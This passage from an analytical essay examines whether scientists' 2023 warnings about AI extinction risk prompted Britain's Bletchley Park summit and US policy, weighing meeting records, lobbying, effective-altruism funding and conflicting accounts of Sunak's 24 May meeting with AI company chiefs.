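The public can ask the European Commission for minutes of its meetings but, as Corporate Europe Observatory points out, has no such right with MEPs. Transparency International EU, an anti-corruption group, has called on the Commission to also publish the meetings of lower-ranking officials, who often draft the text.

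### Counting the meetings

The most useful period to examine in Britain is 1 April to 6 June 2023, the day before ministers announced the summit. DSIT listed 12 meetings about AI in those weeks, counting ministers who saw the same guests on the same day as attending one meeting. Eight were with companies or investors, two were with Hinton and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, and two were with individuals who had ties to both business and public bodies.

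| Record | Meetings on AI | Companies, investors and trade associations | Academics and research bodies | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT ministers, 1 April to 6 June 2023 | 12 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| One DSIT minister on the AI summit, October 2023 | 27 | 21 | 2 | 4 |
| Senior European Commission officials, 2023 | 97 | 84 | 1 | 12 |

The companies also met ministers earlier. Michelle Donelan, whom Smith replaced for a few months, met Google DeepMind on 26 April and Anthropic the next day, about four weeks after the pause letter. Smith and Jonathan Berry, the junior minister responsible for AI, met Hinton on 10 May, nine days after he announced he was leaving Google. On 18 May Hinton met Alex Burghart, a minister in the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. The Cabinet Office (2023) gave the purpose as "Discuss AI risks", which is more specific than anything DSIT wrote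 about its own AI meetings that spring.

Hinton saw three ministers shortly before the prime minister met the company chiefs. His meetings are good evidence that a public warning could get a scientist access to ministers, since the first came so soon after he spoke out. It is not known whether he changed anybody's mind. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, which organised the two collective warnings, do not appear in DSIT's return for those months, so they seem to have had less direct access to the department than Hinton did.

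Access became more uneven as the summit approached. In August Donelan met Google DeepMind and Anthropic separately, according to DSIT. Eight other organisations, including the Alan Turing Institute, the Trades Union Congress and the Centre for the Governance of AI, shared one roundtable. DSIT (2024), the department's next return, lists 27 meetings about the summit that Berry held in October, 21 of them with industry. These meetings may have influenced the guest list or the agenda, but they came too late to explain why Britain held a summit.

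Counts like these depend on what is treated as one meeting. One of Berry's two academic meetings was a British Academy roundtable with more than 25 organisations, while many of his industry meetings were with single companies. On 17 October Donelan met Bengio alone and also held a roundtable with more than 100 organisations, nearly all of them businesses. The return lists each as one meeting, but Bengio surely got more of her attention than any one company at the roundtable.

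The imbalance was greater in Brussels. Google alone had ten AI meetings with commissioners or their close staff in 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, while all civil society groups together had 12. MEPs registered 277 meetings on AI by mid-October. Two-thirds were with industry, up from 56% in 2019–2022, while civil society's share fell from 13% to about 10%.

These figures do not show that AI companies had unusual access. Civil society had 12% of the Commission's AI meetings in 2023, and Transparency International EU's *New data, more corporate access* found that it had only 16% of all meetings under the next Commission. Businesses dominate meetings in most policy areas.

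Officials often meet companies because they are about to regulate them, so the number of meetings doesn't measure influence. MEPs had 67 AI meetings in March 2023, more than in any other month, just as the Parliament's lead negotiators were proposing duties for general-purpose AI. The proposal probably caused many of the meetings. A scientist who publishes a warning can reach a prime minister through the newspapers without a meeting, so meeting counts systematically understate the influence of public letters.

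Better evidence would come from comparing what someone asked for with what a government then wrote, and checking who else had asked for the same thing. Perrigo's documents make this partly possible for OpenAI, but nobody has published similar documents for Hinton or Bengio.

### Did a funded network carry the message?

Some journalists and campaigners think the important influence was effective altruism, rather than public letters or ordinary company lobbying. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members give high priority to preventing human extinction. Its largest funder at the time was Open Philanthropy, whose money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

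In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. According to a summary of the report in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), each of the three senators leading on AI legislation under majority leader Chuck Schumer had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for AI developers, also had such a fellow, who had come directly from OpenAI. The arrangement was legal, but critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards distant risks and away from rules that would restrict companies immediately.

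Many of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which the Chronicle of Philanthropy describes as a non-profit that trains people with technical expertise and helps them find one- or two-year placements. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, it started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy. The New American reported that Mike Levine, a spokesman for the funder, responded that Horizon was a separate organisation and denied that Open Philanthropy had a say in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Funders can influence an organisation without choosing its staff, but critics would have to show what the fellows advised.

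In 2025, David Sacks, who was advising President Trump on AI, revived the accusations against Open Philanthropy. Its spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that AI posed "unprecedented risks", that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view, and that the organisation also wanted the technology's benefits.

The Citizens, a British non-profit that investigates technology and democracy, made a similar case about the Frontier AI Taskforce, as the government renamed its foundation model taskforce. It described the members' ties to technology companies and effective altruism:

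- Paul Christiano had worked at OpenAI until 2021 and had advised Open Philanthropy when it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. He was also living with Open Philanthropy's executive director at the time.
- Matt Clifford, the prime minister's joint representative for the summit, had co-founded an investment company, Entrepreneur First, in which Hassabis had put money.
- David Krueger had received about $2.3 million in funding from bodies linked to effective altruism.
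- Bengio's institute, Mila, had received $10 million from Google since 2016.

The Citizens did not print replies from any of them. DSIT did not respond to Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, a shorter version of the investigation, but the taskforce had already said in its first progress report that all appointments would follow the department's policy on conflicts of interest. The Citizens showed that these people had connections, most of them on the public record, but did not show that any member gave advice to please a funder.

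The government announced the taskforce's advisory board in September, three months after it announced the summit. As board members, Bengio and Christiano could therefore have influenced the summit's agenda, but not the decision to hold it. Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First, had earlier access. DSIT listed it as meeting Smith on 11 May and again on 22 May, the second time about AI, but did not name the person who attended.

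The fellows Politico described in Washington worked mostly in Congress, which created none of the 2023 initiatives. Some worked in the departments of defence, state and homeland security, so they may have contributed to the executive order. The published reports do not attribute any specific clause to them.

If the network did persuade officials, concern about extinction mattered but the public warnings mattered less, because a fellow can brief a senator whether or not anyone publishes a letter. The warnings could also have helped the network, since a senator who had just read the extinction statement would have been more likely to listen to a fellow who could explain it. Either way, the network and the companies are not one lobby. The Washington Examiner notes that effective altruists tend to support limits on exports of advanced chips, while Altman has argued that American companies have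 enough of them.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets the government to make rules that serve the industry instead of the public. In this view, the AI companies promoted talk of extinction because it was good for business. The Citizens accused them of "pulling up the drawbridge" so that smaller competitors could not follow. Corporate Europe Observatory thought such talk helped companies get access to politicians, look virtuous while giving up little, and distract from harms that AI was already causing.

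The AI Now Institute adds that within 15 months Altman went from calling regulation "essential" in Congress to lobbying against a minor safety provision. This suggests that his support for regulation depended on what the rules were and how likely they were to pass. But political opinion had turned against regulation in the meantime, so his reversal does not prove that he was insincere in May 2023.

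The accusation that AI companies wanted to burden smaller competitors is harder to support than the one about distraction. Licences would probably have favoured large companies, which can afford lawyers and safety teams. But in Brussels, Google opposed special duties for the most capable models, and Microsoft argued that the law should cover only those models. A company trying to burden its smaller rivals would have asked for strict rules that applied to everyone. Their positions fit a simpler aim of avoiding binding duties for as long as possible.

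Capture also cannot explain why so many academics were worried. Hinton gave up a job at Google. Russell and Bengio signed the pause letter, which would have stopped the largest companies from training their best models. Bengio had commercial ties through Mila and the sale of his start-up, Element AI, but a scientist trying to please Google would hardly have called for such a halt. People with commercial interests did not always raise the alarm, either. Yann LeCun, who worked at Meta and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the extinction statement.

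A weaker version of the argument survives these objections. It requires only that the companies found the fear of extinction useful, not that they invented it. The economist Bruce Yandle described alliances of this kind in the 1980s. Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists out of conviction and the bootleggers because the laws removed legal competition. Politicians could quote the Baptists in public while taking money from the bootleggers.

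Something similar may have happened in 2023. The scientists made it respectable for a prime minister to talk about extinction, and the companies offered him measures they could accept, such as voluntary testing and international talks. The scientists would have influenced what governments discussed, while the companies had more influence over how strong their measures were. That would explain why governments adopted some of the scientists' language but few of the binding measures in the pause letter.

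## Why did Britain call the AI Safety Summit?

Accounts differ on whether the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement prompted Britain's summit. Britain announced the summit on 7 June 2023, eight days after the statement was published, which looks like good evidence that the scientists prompted it. Rishi Sunak, who made the decision as prime minister, later described the day he had the idea, which was in late May, before the statement was public. Two other people with knowledge of the events remember that Sunak was already worried about a text that sounds exactly like the statement.

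### From a laptop to Downing Street

Sunak met Sam Altman before most people had heard of ChatGPT. *Matt Clifford*, a profile in The Observer (Clarke, 2025), traced the contact to a board meeting of Entrepreneur First, Clifford's investment company, in the summer of 2022. After the meeting, Reid Hoffman, an American investor who then sat on OpenAI's board, showed Clifford an early version of ChatGPT. Clifford asked it for a dialogue between God and the pope about what AI would mean for the Catholic Church, and it produced a coherent script at once. He then asked whether Hoffman had shown it to any governments, and Hoffman had not.

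Clifford had just become chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government body that funds ambitious science. He arranged through his contacts there for Altman to meet Sunak, who would soon become prime minister. The introduction also came through a business connection. Hoffman had joined a $12.4 million funding round for Entrepreneur First in 2017, according to ITPro's *Who is Matt Clifford?*

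The demonstration impressed Sunak, but several people told Clarke that Sunak did not immediately understand what it meant, and that the worldwide reaction to ChatGPT a few months later caught him off guard. He could not have called a summit in the summer of 2022, before he took office, but the white paper his government published five months into his term still followed his predecessors' approach. Seeing the product early and meeting the head of the company were evidently not enough to change his policy.

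| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | Hoffman shows Clifford an early ChatGPT; Clifford arranges a meeting between Sunak and Altman |
| October 2022 | Sunak becomes prime minister |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 13 March 2023 | Britain announces its foundation model taskforce |
| 29 March | The government publishes its white paper; the pause letter becomes public |
| Late April | The taskforce gets £100 million; the science secretary meets Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
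| 1 May | Geoffrey Hinton announces that he has left Google |
| 10 and 18 May | Hinton meets three British ministers |
| 20 May | G7 leaders create the Hiroshima AI Process |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 25 May | By his own account, Sunak tells his staff to bring world leaders together |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |
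| 5 June | Newspapers report Clifford's warning about dangerous AI |
| 7 June | Britain announces a summit for the autumn |
| 12 June | Sunak tells a technology conference that AI's pioneers are warning of extreme risks |
| 24 August | The government says that the summit will take place in November |
| 26 October | Sunak quotes the extinction statement in a speech |
| 1–2 November | The summit takes place at Bletchley Park |
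| 8 November | Clifford gives evidence to MPs |

British policy changed between 29 March and late May. Dragos Tudorache, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, thought Sunak started to warn about AI in earnest only after the pause letter. He said in ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) that everyone in Britain had been "asleep at the wheel" until then.

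The dates fit Tudorache's account, but they would also fit several other causes, because GPT-4, Hinton's departure and the G7 discussions all came within about two months of the letter. Tudorache was also complaining that Britain had been slow and was still doing nothing about the risks it described, not trying to explain why Sunak changed his mind.

### The meeting of 24 May

On 24 May Sunak met Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei in Downing Street. According to a readout the UK government published that day, they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", along with voluntary measures the companies might take. Sunak told them that AI safety would increasingly be an international endeavour, and that Britain was "well placed to lead the international discussion" of the safeguards needed. The readout contains no mention of a summit or of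 any statement by scientists.

On 24 May, six days before the extinction statement came out, Downing Street was already using the phrase "existential threats" in an official document and looking for a leading international role. The published statement therefore cannot have given Sunak either idea. Two weeks after that document, the UK government wrote in its summit announcement that Britain was "well-placed to convene discussions on the future of AI". The summit looks like a way of carrying out the ambition officials had recorded in May.

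The readout doesn't show who brought up existential threats. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), citing two unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting, reports that Sunak did. After a polite conversation about the British economy, he surprised his visitors by saying that he wanted to talk about risks. He was worried by a declaration they had signed, which said that AI was as risky as pandemics or nuclear war, and asked why they had signed it. He also invited them to the summit and persuaded each of them to let British officials test their companies' new models before release.

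Sunak told the story differently about two and a half years after the summit, in *AI's Mythos Moment*, an episode of Tools and Weapons, the podcast hosted by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. He said the three men had come to tell him that their technology was improving so quickly that it surprised them, and that it would bring dangers he would have to deal with while in office. He thought about this overnight and told his staff the next day, "We need to do something about this." He wanted a separate meeting of world leaders on AI, with the companies in the room because they, rather than governments, had developed the technology.

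These accounts conflict. TIME reports that Sunak raised the risks and already had a summit to invite people to, while Sunak says the company chiefs raised them and he thought of the summit afterwards.

Accounts disagree about who raised the risks, and the answer greatly affects how much credit the scientists deserve. If Sunak was already worried when he came to the meeting on 24 May, he could have been alarmed by Hinton, who had just met three of his ministers, or by the signatories of the pause letter, but it could equally have been an adviser. If the company chiefs alarmed him, the scientists can at most have made him readier to listen.

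The two accounts of when Sunak had the idea of a summit differ by only a day, and both date it to before the extinction statement was public.

### A declaration that nobody had published

TIME's description of the declaration fits the extinction statement, which all three chiefs signed. But the statement was not public until 30 May, so Sunak should not have been able to ask about it on 24 May.

The date of the meeting is well established. The government dated its readout, and TIME's account points to the same day. It describes the taskforce as a month old, which fits its funding in late April, and places the meeting about three weeks before Sunak's speech of 12 June. So either Sunak knew about a text that was still private, or he was asking about something else, or the two witnesses misremembered the conversation.

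Sunak could have known about the statement before it was published. The Center for AI Safety checked signatures individually, so the text must have circulated for some time beforehand. The three executives may have signed by 24 May, and an adviser who knew people in the field could have received a copy. The statement could then have contributed to the decision to hold a summit. But it would still have been a private document, and it would have caught Sunak's attention because the three executives had signed it. The publicity that the organisers wanted could not have contributed to a decision made that week.

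The witnesses could also have merged separate events. Their account appeared about 20 months after the meeting, when they already knew that the chiefs had signed the statement and that Sunak had quoted it in a speech. Sunak might have asked the chiefs on 24 May why they kept calling their own products dangerous, then brought up the statement when he next spoke to them.

TIME's article may also reflect hindsight in its account of the summit. It says that Sunak invited the chiefs to a summit Britain was planning for November. The June announcement said only "this autumn", and the government gave the month in a release of 24 August, which Bletchley Park (2023) reposted. The journalist may have added the month for his readers, or officials may have picked it early. If the witnesses did merge events, the statement played no part in the meeting of 24 May, though it could still have affected what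 the government did between 30 May and 7 June.

It is harder to find another text that Sunak could have meant. The pause letter was public by then, but none of the three chiefs had signed it. OpenAI had compared AI with nuclear technology when it proposed an international agency, but that proposal came from one company, not all three. If Sunak meant that proposal, the credit would belong to OpenAI rather than the statement's organisers.

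The most likely explanation is that separate events have merged in memory, because people often remember things in the wrong order. It is also quite possible that the statement was known about early, but unlikely that the memory refers to a different text. The Center for AI Safety's emails and officials' briefing for Sunak could probably settle the question. The emails would show whether the three men had signed by 24 May, and the briefing would show what officials suggested he ask.

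### Thirteen days

The idea of a summit came up on 25 May, but that does not mean the government had decided to hold one. Sunak said on the Tools and Weapons podcast that some people in government were nervous about organising a global summit on a new subject in only six months. He compared their reaction to the television comedy *Yes, Prime Minister*, in which civil servants call a decision "brave" when they think it is reckless.

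The extinction statement may have helped Sunak persuade hesitant officials. On 30 May, hundreds of experts, including the three men he had just met, publicly endorsed the concern that he wanted other leaders to discuss. But when Sunak explained how he overcame the doubts, he spoke about championing the summit himself and about support from President Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. He also said that the companies were keen.

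Sunak's trip to Washington is enough to explain why the announcement came on 7 June, even without the statement. He was there for talks with Biden, and a summit gave him something to announce. The UK government used the same press release for business news, including the American software company Palantir's decision to make Britain its European base for AI. Officials mentioned the experts' warning, but everyone they quoted apart from Sunak worked for a company, including Hassabis and Amodei. Officials could have collected these quotations within a week of the statement, but it would have been easier if they had started earlier.

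Clifford, who was then advising Sunak on the taskforce, also spoke publicly about catastrophe that week. He told the broadcaster TalkTV that within two years AI could be behind advances that "kill many humans", according to The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023). He also said that people did not yet know how to control these models. IET's *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister’s adviser warns* reported his view that people could already use AI to create recipes for biological weapons or to launch large cyberattacks. Clifford later said that the headlines did not reflect his views.

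Max Tegmark's theory was that the warnings made it respectable for other people to voice the same fears, and Clifford's bluntness a few days after the extinction statement fits that theory. The statement could have affected how freely he spoke, but he didn't need scientists to alert him to AI. After Hoffman's demonstration in 2022, his first thought had been to text his wife, "What are our kids going to do?", and he was already writing a weekly newsletter about AI and geopolitics.

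### What Clifford told MPs

Clifford became one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit. Six days after it ended, he answered questions from Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. The transcript, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), contains the fullest early explanation of why Sunak acted.

Clifford's reasons were about the technology. He said GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and that companies would release models in 2024 that cost 10 to 100 times as much. He said more investment reliably produced more capable systems, but nobody could predict what those systems would be able to do. By default, almost anybody would be able to use them, including people who wanted to do harm. Clifford said Sunak had remarked in the summer that existing systems already "surprised their creators" and that this was "the calm before the storm".

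The session included 103 questions. Neither Clifford nor Emran Mian, a senior official who appeared with him, mentioned the pause letter, the extinction statement or Hinton.

Their silence is only weak evidence that the warnings did not prompt the summit. The chair had asked Clifford how the government defined safety, not what had prompted the summit, and the MPs spent much of the session on whether regulators had enough powers. A government representative also has some reason to present a decision as the government's own idea. And Clifford had joined the department only ten weeks earlier, around the end of August, so he may have known about the June decision partly at second hand. Still, he spoke at length about why the prime minister acted, and he would probably have mentioned a scientists' letter if it had been decisive.

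Clifford's explanation also doesn't rule out the warnings, because someone had to tell Sunak what the next models might be like. The company chiefs were best placed to do so because they knew their own budgets. According to Sunak, they also told him on 24 May that their systems' progress had surprised them. Clifford gave MPs a very similar account, which supports the view that the companies supplied the argument, but he may have heard the story from Sunak, so his account isn't independent confirmation.

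Mian also told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the taskforce's advisory board, which the government announced in September, "was how we got to know Yoshua Bengio". Bengio was one of the two most prominent scientists behind the statement, and he chaired the scientific report that countries commissioned at the summit. If Mian was right, Bengio had little or no contact with the department when Sunak decided on a summit. Ministers could have read his warnings, but he was apparently not advising them in private.

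Clifford put more weight on Sunak himself in a later interview (ChinaTalk, *Matt Clifford*). He said much of what happened in 2023 came from the prime minister's belief that there was "a limited window of time to act" and that Britain was small and nimble enough to use it. He thought Google DeepMind's presence in Britain had mattered a great deal, because politicians could talk to Hassabis and his team. World-class universities helped too, although he thought academic research had become less relevant in AI than in earlier scientific breakthroughs.

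### What Sunak said in his speeches

Sunak referred to the warnings in public at least twice. According to TIME, he said in his speech of 12 June that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning about risks, including "the most extreme risks of all". He did not make clear in that passage whether he meant academics like Hinton or the executives he had met.

Sunak (2023) was more specific in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given on 26 October at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. He quoted the extinction statement in full and attributed it to hundreds of leading AI experts. He then said that when "so many of the biggest developers of this technology themselves" gave such warnings, leaders had a responsibility to act. His reason for acting was thus that the people building the technology feared it, although the first two signatories listed were academics. He gave the same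 reason on the podcast years later.

The speeches are weak evidence about what happened in May. Sunak had already announced the summit, and in October, a week before it opened, he was defending it against critics who thought it too gloomy. He limited what he took from the statement, saying that nobody needed to lose sleep over extinction and that some experts thought it would never happen. He promised government testing of AI models but refused to "rush to regulate", and argued that leading on safety would bring jobs and investment to Britain.

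Sunak has since emphasised other reasons. At an AI summit in India, he said that the telephone took about 75 years to reach 100 million users and ChatGPT took two months, and that leaders needed a regular forum to discuss AI (NDTV's *No Better Place Than India To Discuss AI Transformation*). His explanations are compatible, but he seems to choose among them to suit his audience.

### The witnesses' interests

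By the time he told his story on Smith's podcast, Sunak was advising both Microsoft and Anthropic. He was at Microsoft for one of its events, talking to its president, and he gave Anthropic's chief executive part of the credit for the summit. These ties may have influenced his account. But politicians rarely play down their own foresight, and the version in TIME, where Sunak takes the initiative and startles three technology executives, flatters him more, which is a reason to believe the podcast version.

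Nobody can weigh the interests of TIME's two witnesses without knowing who they are. Former aides to Sunak would have reason to make him look prescient, while people from the companies might prefer a story in which the idea of access to the models came from the government rather than their employers.

Clifford's career has also moved towards the industry. He became the Labour prime minister's AI Opportunities Adviser, and ministers accepted all 50 of his recommendations for using AI and building up the British industry, according to Kennedy Trust's *Harnessing the power of AI*. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* reported that he had financial interests in almost 500 technology firms. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* reported that he has since joined Anthropic as managing director of international affairs, and objected that he would now compete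 with the British start-ups he was meant to champion.

Less than two years after warning of deaths in June 2023, the adviser was advising on AI's benefits. This may reflect a new job more than a change of mind, since he had told MPs in 2023 that AI was "not a doom and gloom story". His testimony also came before the Anthropic job, so that job cannot have influenced it. But when he testified he was about to return to his company, in which Hoffman and Hassabis had both invested, so he was hardly a neutral judge of whether technology executives or academics had mattered more.

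Most of the people who have described the decision in detail are politicians, investors and officials who worked with the industry, so the available accounts lean towards the companies. Hinton and the organisers of the two collective warnings were not at the meeting of 24 May, and would have their own biases.

### Would there have been a summit without the warnings?

The extinction statement was probably not necessary for the summit. Two accounts that disagree about much else both place the idea of a summit before the statement's publication. If the statement was necessary, the probability of two such accounts seems to be about 0.2, because Sunak might have seen it early or needed it to win over his officials. If it was not necessary, the probability is perhaps 0.8. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.25. For someone who first gave the statement a one in four chance of having been necessary,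 or odds of 1 to 3, the odds fall to 1 to 12, or about 8%.

Sunak quoted the statement in October, which raises the estimate slightly. With a likelihood ratio of 1.5, as in the earlier worked example, the odds become 1 to 8, or 11%. Clifford's silence lowers the estimate again. These inputs are guesses, but they would have to be quite different to move the estimate far from 10%.

The earlier warnings are harder to rule out as a cause, since the pause letter and Hinton's resignation both came before 24 May. Without them, Altman would still have toured capitals asking for international rules, and the company chiefs would still have had reasons to see Sunak. But Sunak might have paid less attention if nobody outside the companies had said the same thing. A reasonable estimate is a 10% to 30% chance that Britain would not have called the summit if every prominent scientist had stayed quiet that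 spring.

Sunak also had motives that did not depend on scientists. *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* (Gill, 2023), an article for the think tank Institute for Government, suggested that he might have seen AI as his best chance of a lasting legacy and a welcome distraction from problems at home. Gill also thought Sunak should be taken at his word, because a summit on AI was unlikely to win votes. ITPro Today reported that other observers saw the summit as an attempt to regain influence after Brexit and attract technology companies. These motives explain why he wanted an international event but not why he chose safety as its subject, since a summit on investment would have served them at least as well.

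### Why in 2023?

Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that it had been important to hold the summit quickly, because the next generation of models was due in 2024. Sunak had another reason to hurry, because he had to call an election by January 2025 and his party was unpopular. Either reason would have favoured a summit within months of his having the idea.

The extinction statement could have changed the summit's timing only slightly, because Sunak already wanted a summit within about six months and his trip to Washington gave him an obvious day to announce it. At most, the statement may have stopped nervous officials from delaying the announcement to work out more of the details. The earlier warnings could have had a larger effect if they were why Sunak was thinking about extreme risks in May instead of the autumn. But the meeting with the company chiefs is enough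 to explain that too, at least by Sunak's own account.

### Why loss of control rather than jobs or copyright?

The best argument that scientists' warnings mattered is the summit's subject. In July 2022, British ministers told regulators not to concentrate on hypothetical risks. By November 2023, they were asking 28 countries to discuss the loss of human control over AI.

Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, told ITPro Today that Sunak chose existential risk to avoid duplicating work in other forums such as the G7. White was a serving official explaining a policy under attack, but his account makes sense. The G7 had already taken on copyright, disinformation and responsible use, and its leaders settled that list four days before Sunak met the company chiefs.

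Some combination of scientists and executives must have persuaded Sunak that extinction was a fit subject for world leaders, or at least that he would not look ridiculous for raising it. A gap in other governments' agendas does not explain why he thought so. Tegmark's claim about respectability is most plausible here. Hinton's resignation, in particular, made it hard to dismiss fears of extinction as a sales technique.

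The official texts show a growing emphasis on extreme risks. On 24 May officials mentioned risks ranging from disinformation to existential threats. On 7 June they promised that the summit would consider "the risks of AI, including frontier systems". In October Sunak spoke of losing control of AI completely, and in November Clifford said that the summit had focused "in particular on catastrophic risk". The extinction statement could have caused this shift, but so could Clifford or the specialists whom the taskforce hired over the summer.

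The warnings supplied few of the details of the summit's agenda. The signatories of the extinction statement named no particular danger from AI, whereas British officials planned sessions at Bletchley Park on misuse and on systems that escape human control. Specialists had been writing about such dangers for years. While preparing the summit, Clifford visited the Beijing Academy of AI, where researchers talked about self-replicating systems and about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. He told ChinaTalk that their list of risks closely resembled what one would read on an effective altruism forum, though he did not know how far one had caused the other.

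Sunak said on Tools and Weapons that the summit's most important agreement was for governments to learn to test AI models themselves, and for companies to share new models with them before release. If TIME's witnesses are right, he had obtained the first promises of this kind on 24 May. British officials asked for the models' weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model itself. The companies refused, and the officials settled for testing the models through a chat interface. According to TIME, the officials thought keeping the companies cooperative was more important than winning the argument.

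The summit also dealt with risks other than catastrophe. Clifford, who counted bias as a safety risk, told MPs that one session had opened with a demonstration of social bias, in which an AI model gave less ambitious advice to a person who seemed to be working class. If the organisers had wanted only to carry out the wishes of the extinction statement's signatories, they would not have needed that session.

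There is about an even chance that the summit would have given noticeably less attention to loss of control without any of the spring's warnings. The chance that it would not have happened at all without them is much lower. The extinction statement alone is much less likely to have changed the summit's focus, since Sunak was already discussing existential threats before it appeared. Drafts of the agenda from June and July 2023 would be the best test. If the first draft included sessions on loss of control, the idea probably came out of the May meetings. If officials added them later, the next step would be to find out who asked for them.

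## How much did the warnings shape action in Washington, Brussels and the United Nations?

Rishi Sunak made the decision on Britain's summit himself, so most of the evidence about it concerns him over a few weeks. Decisions in Washington, in Brussels and at the United Nations involved more people and took longer. Several of President Biden's aides have described what made him care about AI, and twelve members of the European Parliament (MEPs) put their reaction to the pause letter in writing. The evidence from the UN is mostly speeches.

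### The first reaction in Washington

A reporter asked about the pause letter at the White House briefing on 30 March, the day after it became public. The press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, answered that the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights already dealt with a number of the signatories' concerns, and that a "comprehensive process" on AI was under way across the government. TechTarget's *Effort to pause AI development lands with thud in Washington* reported that lawmakers generally ignored the letter. Senator Gary Peters, who had led a hearing on AI that month, had issued no response. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought the country needed to upgrade what it had already started, rather than create a fundamentally new system for governing AI as the signatories assumed.

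Jean-Pierre was unlikely to admit that a letter had caught the administration unprepared, so her answer is weak evidence. Staff at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, were more optimistic in their newsletter the following week, writing that prominent people's calls for regulation might make the White House and Congress more open to it. This was a forecast, and they had no policy change to report.

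The CSET newsletter also shows that it is risky to credit a letter with a policy just because the two are similar. Emily Bender and her co-authors on a 2021 paper about language models had published a reply to the pause letter that accused its signatories of "fearmongering and AI hype", but they too wanted more regulation and ways to label synthetic material. When American officials later adopted watermarking, they could have taken the idea from either group.

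### What the president heard

On 4 April, six days after the letter, Biden met his Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts, to discuss AI. He spoke of risks to society, the economy and national security (Biden, 2023, *Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology*). He recalled the Blueprint, complained about what social media had done to young people, and said companies should make sure their products were safe before release. Asked whether AI was dangerous, he replied, "It remains to be seen. It could be." He did not mention the letter. The council then briefed him in private, according to *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities* (Ambrose, 2023).

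Those at the meeting may have discussed the letter in private. The letter is less likely to have prompted the meeting, because a president's staff usually set his schedule and the subject of such a briefing more than a week ahead. An invitation or draft agenda from before 29 March would confirm this.

TIME's *Arati Prabhakar* (2024) describes how Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, also demonstrated ChatGPT to him around this time, about six months before he signed the executive order. They asked it about a fairly obscure legal case that he knew, then had it explain the case to a young child and write a legal brief and a song. Biden immediately turned to how people would use it. TIME's writer suggested that the order might not have happened without Prabhakar. This is another counterfactual claim, and it comes from a list of influential people, whose writers have a reason to make their subjects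 look influential.

Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who led the work on the order, gave the fullest account. In POLITICO's profile of him, *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*, he described a meeting that spring with Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, and two of Harris's colleagues at the Center for Humane Technology. They told him that new tools would soon find holes in computer code instantly and copy a voice from three seconds of speech. According to someone who was there, Harris said society had already lost its first battle with AI, over social media. Reed said the meeting strengthened his view that AI could disrupt American life, mainly by making it hard to tell what was real.

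Harris had signed the pause letter, so at least one signatory was talking to Reed, the official who mattered most. But Reed had helped set up Harris's organisation in 2018, so Harris hardly needed the letter to get a meeting. The points Reed took from the conversation were also closer to his own old concerns than to the letter's. He had worked on California's privacy law and co-written an attack on the legal immunity of internet companies. Early in Biden's term he gave a colleague a handwritten list of problems in technology policy, with AI last. After a national privacy bill failed in 2022, the White House became the likelier place for new technology policy.

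This history suggests another possible cause, the government's experience with social media. Biden and Reed believed that the government had acted too late on social media, and they didn't want to repeat the mistake. Biden brought up social media on 4 April and again on 20 June, when he met outside experts in San Francisco. In *Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2023), he said he had a lot to learn and talked about privacy, bias, disinformation and testing before release. He did not mention extinction, although the extinction statement had been published only three weeks earlier.

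Biden had come closer to the subject on 1 June, when he told graduates that he had met eight leading AI scientists in the Oval Office and that some were "very worried that AI can actually overtake human thinking and planning" (Biden 2023, *Commencement Address at the United States Air Force Academy in Colorado Springs*). This is the best evidence that scientists' fears of losing control reached the president directly. He spoke two days after the extinction statement came out, but he gave neither the date of the private meeting nor the scientists' names. If it took place before 30 May, the statement cannot have prompted it. The visitor logs for that spring might identify the eight scientists, whose names could then be checked against the signatories of both texts.

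A private briefing counts as influence by scientists, but it counts as influence by a public warning only if the warning led to the invitation. Hinton got meetings with British ministers soon after he spoke out, and something similar may have happened in Washington, though nobody involved has publicly described it that way.

### The president and the film

Reed named a film as one influence on Biden, who had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David, the presidential retreat. In the film, a rogue AI sinks a submarine and kills its crew. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) quotes Reed as saying that "if he hadn't already been concerned", the president saw "plenty more to worry about".

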